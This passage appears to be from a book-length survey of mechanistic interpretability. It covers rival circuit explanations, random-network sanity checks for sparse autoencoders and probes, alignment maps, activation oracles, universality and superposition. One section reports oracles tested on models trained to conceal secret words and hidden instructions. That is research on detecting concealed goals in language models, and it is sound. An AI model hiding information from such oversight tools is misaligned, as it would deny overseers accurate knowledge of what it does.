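Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave every correct answer on their own. They could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with the activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started with two algorithms and used interchange interventions to find parts of the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Perfect accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show that a network uses one algorithm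 and not another.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that the circuit-first method found rose from 38 to about 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one unnecessary connection. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Perhaps a model that does many things has fewer competing explanations. But a larger network they trained on images of handwritten 0s and 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in their experiments, because several were often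 equally simple.

Even a well-supported explanation can meet a rival, as the dispute over where small addition networks multiply shows.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues note that the developers of the search method Makelov had criticised defended it this way, pointing out that its results still let researchers predict and control a model's outputs. This defence is reasonable if the goal is control, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator who wants to know what a model will do in new situations, because explanations that fit every input so far may predict different outputs for the next one.

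### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the ones that would come out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for interpretability methods, which is to test them on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if a method finds a convincing mechanism in one, we should not trust it when it finds one in a trained model.

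SAEs often fail this check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. To score each feature automatically, they had a language model write a description based on texts that activated it. The same model then received passages with certain words marked and had to use the description to identify the passages where those words had activated the feature.

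In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained originals. This is probably because a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "papers" or "small", and a description of that feature will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

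An accurate description of a feature is not evidence that the model learned anything interesting. Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones: in trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, while in random networks most stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't show whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found something the model learned, but they don't conclude that SAEs never do.

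Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE rather than the trained network. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of making precise edits to a model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. In one version, the feature directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, so they were not completely arbitrary. But if ordinary SAEs scored well because they had found the network's real features, this restriction should have lowered the scores much more.

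The same researchers also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features so they could check an SAE's results directly. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Different SAE training runs on the same network can also produce different features, which makes it even harder to tell which ones belong to the model.

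*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network, repeats it on B random copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of the copies matches the trained network, 20 are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

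Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on random copies of it changes the meaning of some familiar results. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. A random network still preserves a good deal of information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are strong clues to its verdict. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes did significantly better than those on random copies only at BERT's middle layers.

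A third experiment had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The numbers that the model assigns to each token before its first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation on their own, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

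*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. Passing it shows that a result depends on what the network learned, but the researcher may still have described the mechanism wrongly. Networks from early in training can also serve as controls, as they did in Nanda and colleagues' study of addition.

### Alignment maps

Causal abstraction has a related weakness. A variable in the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that each variable is in one place. They can then swap the variable's value and convert the result back into ordinary activations. These maps are usually linear, and in practice they only rotate or reflect the space of activations.

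*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output.

The proof uses the fact that each input produces a distinct pattern of activations if the network loses no information. A flexible enough map can use these patterns as labels and turn each swap into activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm. The right answers then come from whoever prepared the map, as they do in Block's conversation machine, so a perfect match gives no evidence of how the network works.

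This can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply the other name. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Pythia models with random weights can't do this task, but their interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100% with a flexible map, because the map had in effect learned the task itself.

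Researchers can avoid this by restricting the maps they allow. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were almost perfect from the start of training. Linear maps therefore seem to reveal more about the model. But using them assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this task but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn some of it.

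Testing on new examples is another safeguard, but the examples have to be different enough from the training data. A flexible learned map did well on new sentences when the names in them had appeared in its training data, but badly when they had not. Benchmark designers use the same safeguard against memorised answers, and it has the same limitation there.

### Turning activations into words

Some recent tools use a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, rather than looking for circuits. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built such a tool by further training a copy of the model under study, called the oracle, to accept activations as part of its prompt. The researcher runs the original model on a text, saves some activations, and asks the oracle a question about them, such as whether the text is positive.

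The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the researcher adds a list of saved activations, v, to the oracle's own activations, h, after an early layer:

new h = h + |h| × v/|v|

The vertical bars stand for length. Dividing by |v| and multiplying by |h| makes the added part as long as h, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions given to a model, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the point where the activations were taken. Any text can supply examples of this last kind. Training took only about 10 hours on a single high-end chip for a model with eight billion weights.

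A language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not the activations support it, so Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with secrets that other researchers had planted. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word but never used it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, models followed hidden instructions that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

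The secret words did not appear in the prompts, so the correct answers must have come from the activations or from lucky guesses, which are unlikely to reach 21%. This is good evidence that oracles can recover hidden information. But nearly four out of five answers were wrong, and someone who didn't already know the word would have trouble telling which ones to believe. Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on a narrow task can leave obvious traces. To reduce this risk, the training data for the secret-word models was 90% ordinary chat.

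An oracle's answer can also be correct without revealing anything about the original model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. If it recovers the words "I loved every minute" from a film review, it can classify the review as positive even if the original model never represented it as positive. A tester can rule this out by asking about things the text doesn't reveal, or by comparing the oracle with a model that sees only the text. Simple black-box methods are also a useful comparison. The best of them did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of planted secret.

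Training a natural language autoencoder includes a partial check on its descriptions. One model describes activations in words, and a second model rebuilds the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly. However, a false detail can survive if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse, and a description that mostly repeats the text that produced the activations might score well.

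A report about activations is best treated as a hypothesis, whichever tool produced it. For example, if an oracle's output indicates that a model has recognised a test, researchers can look for the activations responsible, change them, and see whether the model behaves differently.

### How often researchers check

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. Most had used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, so the results are only indirect evidence about mechanistic work. Of those surveyed, 23.5% had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, and 44.1% said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Even so, about three quarters found the methods at least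 moderately helpful.

The same team used a language model to classify 617 conference papers on explaining AI, including many on SAEs and mechanistic interpretability. Its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. It classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness, which is close to the share of benchmarks for which Bean and colleagues found some evidence of validity. The figures measure different things, but they give little reason to think that either field checks its claims much more often than the other.

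## Is the inside of a neural network a natural object of study?

An explanation can only be faithful to a network if the network has some structure for it to match. Biologists assume that living things have such structure. A cell has a membrane whether or not anyone looks at it, and a biologist who describes the membrane correctly has learned something, even if the description never leads to a medicine. Some interpretability researchers see neural networks the same way. They believe that training produces stable internal structure, which researchers discover rather than invent, and that true statements about this structure are worth having before anyone has found a use for them. Someone could accept that the structure exists and still doubt that it is worth describing, since the grains of sand on a beach also have definite positions that nobody records.

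### The comparison with cells

The best-known case for this view comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay that compares interpretability to early cell biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. He was badly wrong about the crystals. Olah and colleagues think it is useful to state a bold claim clearly even if it may fail, and they offered three of their own:

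1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is universality.

Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons seem to detect curves, each at a particular angle. When the researchers generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph that activated it, the neuron became less active and the detector for the next angle took over. The weights leading into the neuron also fit this interpretation, since they were positive for simpler curve detectors at matching angles and negative for those at opposing angles. The researchers then set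 all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. It would be hard to build a working copy from a badly mistaken account, although they accept that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else.

The researchers also found neurons that nobody had expected, which are active when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Findings like this are good evidence of discovery because they can't have come from the researchers' expectations. But another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so single neurons can't always be the units that the first claim requires, and researchers still disagree about what the right units are.

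Olah and colleagues were also arguing about how to judge interpretability research. At the time, some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted user studies to test whether explanations help people. Both would measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a network. Someone who understands a circuit, for instance, should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. But a claim about a small circuit covers very little of what the model does. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually combine such claims to explain how whole models behave.

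### A strange science

The comparison with biology is imperfect, because a neural network is a mathematical function and its developers already know every number in it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. Neural networks are artificial, like bridges, and formal, like the objects of algebra, but researchers study them by experiment. Interpretability researchers already have the equation, which physicists usually have to find from observations, and they run experiments to learn why it gives the answers it does, especially on inputs that were not in the training data.

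Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and that its internal computation is therefore an implicit explanation of its answers. The researcher's job is to extract this explanation. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the right outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. Suppose that an explanation E predicts the activations sᵢ at each layer i, and that the model's real activations are xᵢ. Then

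E is explanatorily faithful on a set of inputs to the extent that sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

A pocket calculator is behaviourally faithful to a language model that subtracts correctly, since both give 158 for 226 − 68. But if the model reaches 158 by combining many narrow rules, the calculator is not explanatorily faithful to it, because their intermediate steps differ.

Under this definition, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output correctly, which is what someone who treats networks as natural objects wants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation. That is harder to accept after Méloux and colleagues' work on XOR, in which two different algorithms perfectly passed a causal test on the same tiny network. Requiring an explanation to match the activations at every layer is stricter and might rule out some rivals, but nobody has shown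 that it would leave only one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who has to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer its tone. The structure can still be there to be discovered, and explanations made for different purposes can each be wrong about it, just as a hiker's map and a geologist's map of the same valley can each be wrong about where the river is.

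### Do different networks learn the same structure?

Universality matters because it determines whether a finding about one model applies to others. Olah and colleagues ask readers to imagine a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts. Biologists might study the cells of humans and a few important animals, but they would have little reason to develop a general biology of cells. If similar features form across neural networks, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them. Otherwise, they would have to choose a handful of important models and hope that developers stopped changing them every year. Findings about a single model would still be true, but researchers would have much less reason to collect them.

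In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and the detectors for fine and smooth detail in four families of image classifier, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's pictures of objects. They warned that a simple correlation between neurons in two models is weak evidence, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would usually be active on the same pictures.

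Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and text would be like two kinds of shadow cast by the same world, and a model trained on either might infer the structure of that world.

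Instead of looking for matching neurons, Huh and colleagues asked whether two models treat the same things as similar. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the k other pictures whose activations in a vision model were closest to its own. For its caption, they did the same with a language model, and then compared the lists:

agreement = average over all pairs of (items on both lists ÷ k)

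An agreement of 1 would mean that the two models always pick the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had learned only from text. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the weak ones. One possible reason is that each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that must do many tasks has fewer options. Another is that large models can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them.

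Three papers from 2026 tested this evidence, and they disagree about how much of it holds up. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that larger models scored as more alike partly because of their size. Some measures of similarity, which compare all the distances between items at once, give even unrelated models a positive score that rises with the number of activations in a layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

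Their correction was to shuffle the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and recalculate the score many times. They then took the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and for scores with a maximum of 1 calculated

calibrated score = (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if the result was negative. Suppose that a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The large model has the higher raw score, but the calibrated scores are 0.22 for the small one and 0.14 for the large one.

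Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour lists. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close to each other, but not in the overall arrangement.

One weakness of the neighbour lists is that Huh and colleagues drew each list of ten from only about a thousand pictures, so the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items, and agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model might match a car to one photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches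 it to a caption about the same make of car, and both matches would be reasonable. When the researchers lengthened the lists so that they always covered the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. The trend had levelled off when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued when they used the original study's measures of language prediction and common sense.

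Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions largely because their tests differ in strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are far closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from requiring finer agreement. Shi and colleagues also found that applying the calibration to the best match over all layers, as Gröger and colleagues did, can remove a real trend. When Shi and colleagues compared a fixed layer instead, similarity in overall arrangement still rose with the size of the language model. They consider overall convergence an open question.

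The most useful result for interpretability may be one that Koepke and colleagues used as a control. When they compared vision models with each other, and language models with each other, agreement remained between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. A researcher who has explained one language model mostly wants to know whether the explanation will help with the next one, and cares less about agreement with vision models. But two models can place the same sentences close together and still compute with them differently. The small addition networks are a reason for caution, because most of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained did not arrange the numbers in circles.

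None of this depends on whether the models are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are aligned but finds no good reason to infer a Platonic reality from this. Koepke and colleagues point out that we should expect broad agreement among models whose training data overlap. Agreement would support the claim that networks have stable structure whether it came from reality or from overlapping data.

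### Networks as artefacts

One objection is that neural networks are artificial. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and can change any of them. A finding about today's models may therefore be more like a fact about one brand of engine than a fact about cells.

Small design choices change what networks learn. For example, the addition networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied arranged their sums in a disc or a doughnut depending on how they received the two numbers. On a larger scale, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which tested models that predict how a visual scene will change, found evidence of convergence but also limits that depended on the architecture.

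But although developers choose how the network receives its inputs, training produces the disc or the doughnut, and researchers then have to work out how. Botanists can still make discoveries about wheat, even though plant breeders have shaped it. The objection is better as a warning about how long findings will last. If developers replace a model within a few months, a detailed map of it may be out of date before researchers finish it, unless much of the map also fits the replacement.

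Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the objection supports the opposite conclusion. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things. Biologists are not discouraged by their task, and Potts thinks AI researchers should be at least as ambitious.

### The microprocessor test

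An experiment from neuroscience shows that these advantages may not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, carries it out using a few small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic, then reads the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would produce a description like this.

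The researchers had a simulation that gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment and a perfect wiring diagram, which is more complete data than neuroscientists can get from a brain. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, because each transistor is part of some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and another did not. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

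Jonas and Kording analysed the chip's wiring diagram and found groups of similar transistors in regular patterns. They call the result superficially impressive, but it brought them nowhere near an understanding of how the chip works.

The chip was closed, deterministic and built by people, so it had all the advantages Potts claims for neural networks. It was also much smaller than a language model, and its designers had organised it into distinct parts, which training won't necessarily do. Disabling a transistor is the same kind of experiment as ablating a neuron. If disabling transistors could wrongly suggest that one was specific to Donkey Kong, ablating neurons could wrongly suggest that one stands for a concept the network doesn't represent.

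However, the study is evidence about the methods, not about whether there was anything to find. Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, and without that knowledge they could not have said that their methods had failed. The chip is as artificial as any neural network, yet there is a fact about how it adds two numbers, so an artefact can have a structure that researchers get right or wrong.

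Jonas and Kording suggest that they might have learned more from disabling transistors if they had been able to make the chip do the same calculation at every step. This kind of control is very hard to arrange in a brain, but interpretability researchers routinely achieve it by comparing prompts that differ by a single word. Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand, as Korznikov and colleagues did when they tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations.

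### Complex systems and short explanations

A network could have a definite structure that is too complicated for anyone to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every air molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. When a huge number of parts interact weakly, scientists usually make more progress by studying large-scale patterns.

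They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to compress into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the compression would be by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they argue, we could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago. A short explanation is also likely to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

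The size argument is strongest against explaining a whole model at once. Human biology cannot be explained in a paragraph either, and biologists explain one process at a time. Models are also large partly because they have learned so many facts. An explanation of how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin does not have to list every other city, and the same few steps might produce thousands of answers.

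The worry about unusual cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed to perform a particular task, but the components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. If a model relies on many narrow rules, as Llama3-8B seems to for arithmetic, an accurate explanation may have to be long, and a short one will fail in the cases that the missing rules cover.

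Potts replies that arguments of this kind may be right about current methods, and that researchers should therefore look for better ones. That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't show that better methods exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more explicit about what researchers have to assume. They call a concept "alien" if a model relies on it but people could never understand it, however good the explanation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that such concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about how a suitable intelligence behaves, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. In both forms, people may use notes, tools and plenty of time to reach that understanding.

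Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They leave it to others to make it precise, and say that researchers should consider changing direction if even the weak form is false. The evidence so far is mixed. The detectors for fine and smooth detail are encouraging, because people had no such concept beforehand and picked it up easily. But Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations may have no faithful description in human language.

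If alien concepts turned out to be common, networks would still have a definite internal structure, but there would be much less reason to study it by mechanistic methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend studying the inside of models, but through representation engineering, a method they have used themselves, which measures and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how the parts produce them. They disagree with Olah and colleagues mostly about the right scale at which to study networks. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

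### Knowledge without a use

Sceptics ask why anyone should fund a description of the structure that has no use yet, even if it is correct. Olah and colleagues answer with the history of the microscope. The microscope attracted little scientific interest for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was purely descriptive, and biology came to depend on it.

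Potts makes a similar argument about theory. He writes that saying AI doesn't need scientific theories is like saying epidemiologists don't need genetics. He also lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including neural networks themselves and, before modern encryption, number theory. These examples show that a dismissed field can become useful, but not how often this happens, because Potts leaves out the dismissed fields that never became useful.

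Besides drawing on history, Potts gives examples of analysis that led to better models, beginning with an image classifier from 2013. Hendrycks and Hiscott, by contrast, say that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Some sceptics object that the gains Potts describes won't last, because simple methods with more computing power always overtake designs based on human insight. Potts replies that insight can also help simple methods scale up. Researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found better ways to do it, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. He counts this as interpretability "in a broad sense", which is generous, since much of the work was ordinary trial and error guided by analysis.

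When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no study of its circuits helped to find or fix it. Potts concedes that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of adversarial testers in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

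### Laws of training

How neural networks learn might be a better subject for a natural science than what any one of them has learned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of this learning process is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would then be psychology, and most benchmark testing is of this kind.

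One of the regularities they describe concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is how steeply the loss curves as the weights change. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss in one direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the sharpness. Each training step moves the weights downhill by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η:

new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is greater than 2/η, the number in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the sharpness passes 200. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

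Laws like this have some clear advantages over circuits as scientific results, because they are quantitative, anyone can check them, and they hold for networks with different designs. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and they list a precise definition of "feature" among the open problems. But a law about sharpness can't explain why a model answered "Austin". Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, and they see the two fields as complementary.

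They also suggest that training could explain why a mechanism is there, as evolution does in biology. Nanda and colleagues' addition network is a small example. Someone who examined it only halfway through training would have found a confusing mixture of memorised answers and a partly built rotation method, but its training history explains why both were there.

The most famous law in the field concerns performance. Within a family of models, the loss on new text falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

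loss ∝ (computing power)^(−α)

so each doubling of computing power reduces the loss by about the same percentage. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the size of the network. Nobody can yet reliably predict α from the data and the architecture, which Simon and colleagues regard as a decisive test for any theory of these laws. Measuring the loss itself requires only the probabilities that a model gives to the next token, so researchers found this regularity without looking at a single neuron.

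## Are the parts that researchers name really in the network?

A catalogue of a network's parts depends on what researchers count as a part, which could be a neuron, a direction across many neurons, or a group of directions. A law about a model's loss doesn't depend on that choice. For several years most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were the wrong choice. In late 2026 that view met a serious challenge, partly from one of the people who had helped establish it.

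### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious units to start with because they are part of the network's design. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent a huge number of features, most of which are absent from any given input. If each feature corresponds to a direction, keeping the directions at right angles allows a later layer to read one feature without picking up any of another. A network with n neurons can fit only n directions at right angles, but it can represent more features if the directions overlap slightly.

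Suppose that a network has two neurons and five features, A to E, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers that make up the feature's direction, and adds the products. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are

A: 1.00, B: 0.31, C: −0.81, D: −0.81, E: 0.31

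If the later layer subtracts 0.31 from each reading and sets negative results to zero, only A is left. The same steps recover each of the other features when it is active alone, so two neurons can store five features. But the first neuron's activation changes with each of the five, which makes it look polysemantic.

The scheme breaks down when features occur together. If A and C are both active, the activations are (0.19, 0.59) and the readings are

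A: 0.19, B: 0.62, C: 0.19, D: −0.50, E: −0.50

The same subtraction then leaves only B, although B is absent. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network, trained by Anthropic researchers, that had 30 neurons for 400 features. When many features were active at once, the network represented 30 of them with one neuron each and did not represent the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented four features with every three neurons, then three with every two, and eventually eight with every three.

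Larger networks have far more room. To see why, choose directions at random by tossing a coin for each neuron and setting that entry to 1/√n or −1/√n. Measure the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than some small amount ε is at most 2e^(−ε²n/2). Since N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²e^(−ε²n/2). If this is no more than 1, some set of coin tosses must produce no such pair at all, and that is the case whenever

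N ≤ e^(ε²n/4)

With 4,096 neurons, only 4,096 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another. If directions can overlap by up to 0.1, meaning the angles between them are within about 6 degrees of a right angle, at least 28,000 fit. With overlaps of up to 0.2, the figure is about 6 × 10¹⁷.

The network still can't use many features at once. If their directions are random, k active features typically disturb the reading of another feature by about √(k/n), where n is the number of dimensions. With about 4,000 dimensions, 100 active features would cause an error of about 0.16 in a reading that should be 1, and 4,000 would cause an error about as large as the reading itself.

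This arithmetic shows that networks have room for superposition, but not that they use it. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either. A network with two neurons and two features could represent the features as directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Features that depend on the method

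If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers have to find the directions before they can study anything else, and they built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find them. If an SAE's features are the units the network itself uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same model and text and changing only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with the kind of sparsity penalty described earlier were more stable than a newer design that fixes the number of active features. They concluded that an SAE divides up a model's activations in a useful way but doesn't provide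 a complete list of the features the model uses.

Two SAEs with little overlap could both be right if the network has millions of features and each SAE finds only some of them. But then a feature's absence from one SAE would be weak evidence that the network lacks it. A developer who found no feature for deception in one SAE might have found one by training it with a different seed.

The features researchers find also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The two dictionaries can both be accurate, as a road atlas and a street map can, but nobody can say how many features a model has without first choosing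 a level of detail.

Some splits may come from the SAE's training rather than the network. The sparsity penalty favours one direction over two that are often active together, as it did for the activations (3, 4). If blue squares are common in the SAE's training data and the dictionary has a spare entry, training will tend to add a "blue square" feature, even if the network only uses the colour and the shape separately.

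The dictionary therefore depends on which things occur together in the training text and how often they occur. An entry for something rare would do little to lower an SAE's training error. Researchers who wanted a feature for refusing requests got a much clearer one from SAEs trained on chat than from SAEs trained on ordinary web text, which contains few requests to refuse.

### Cammarata's rereading of InceptionV1

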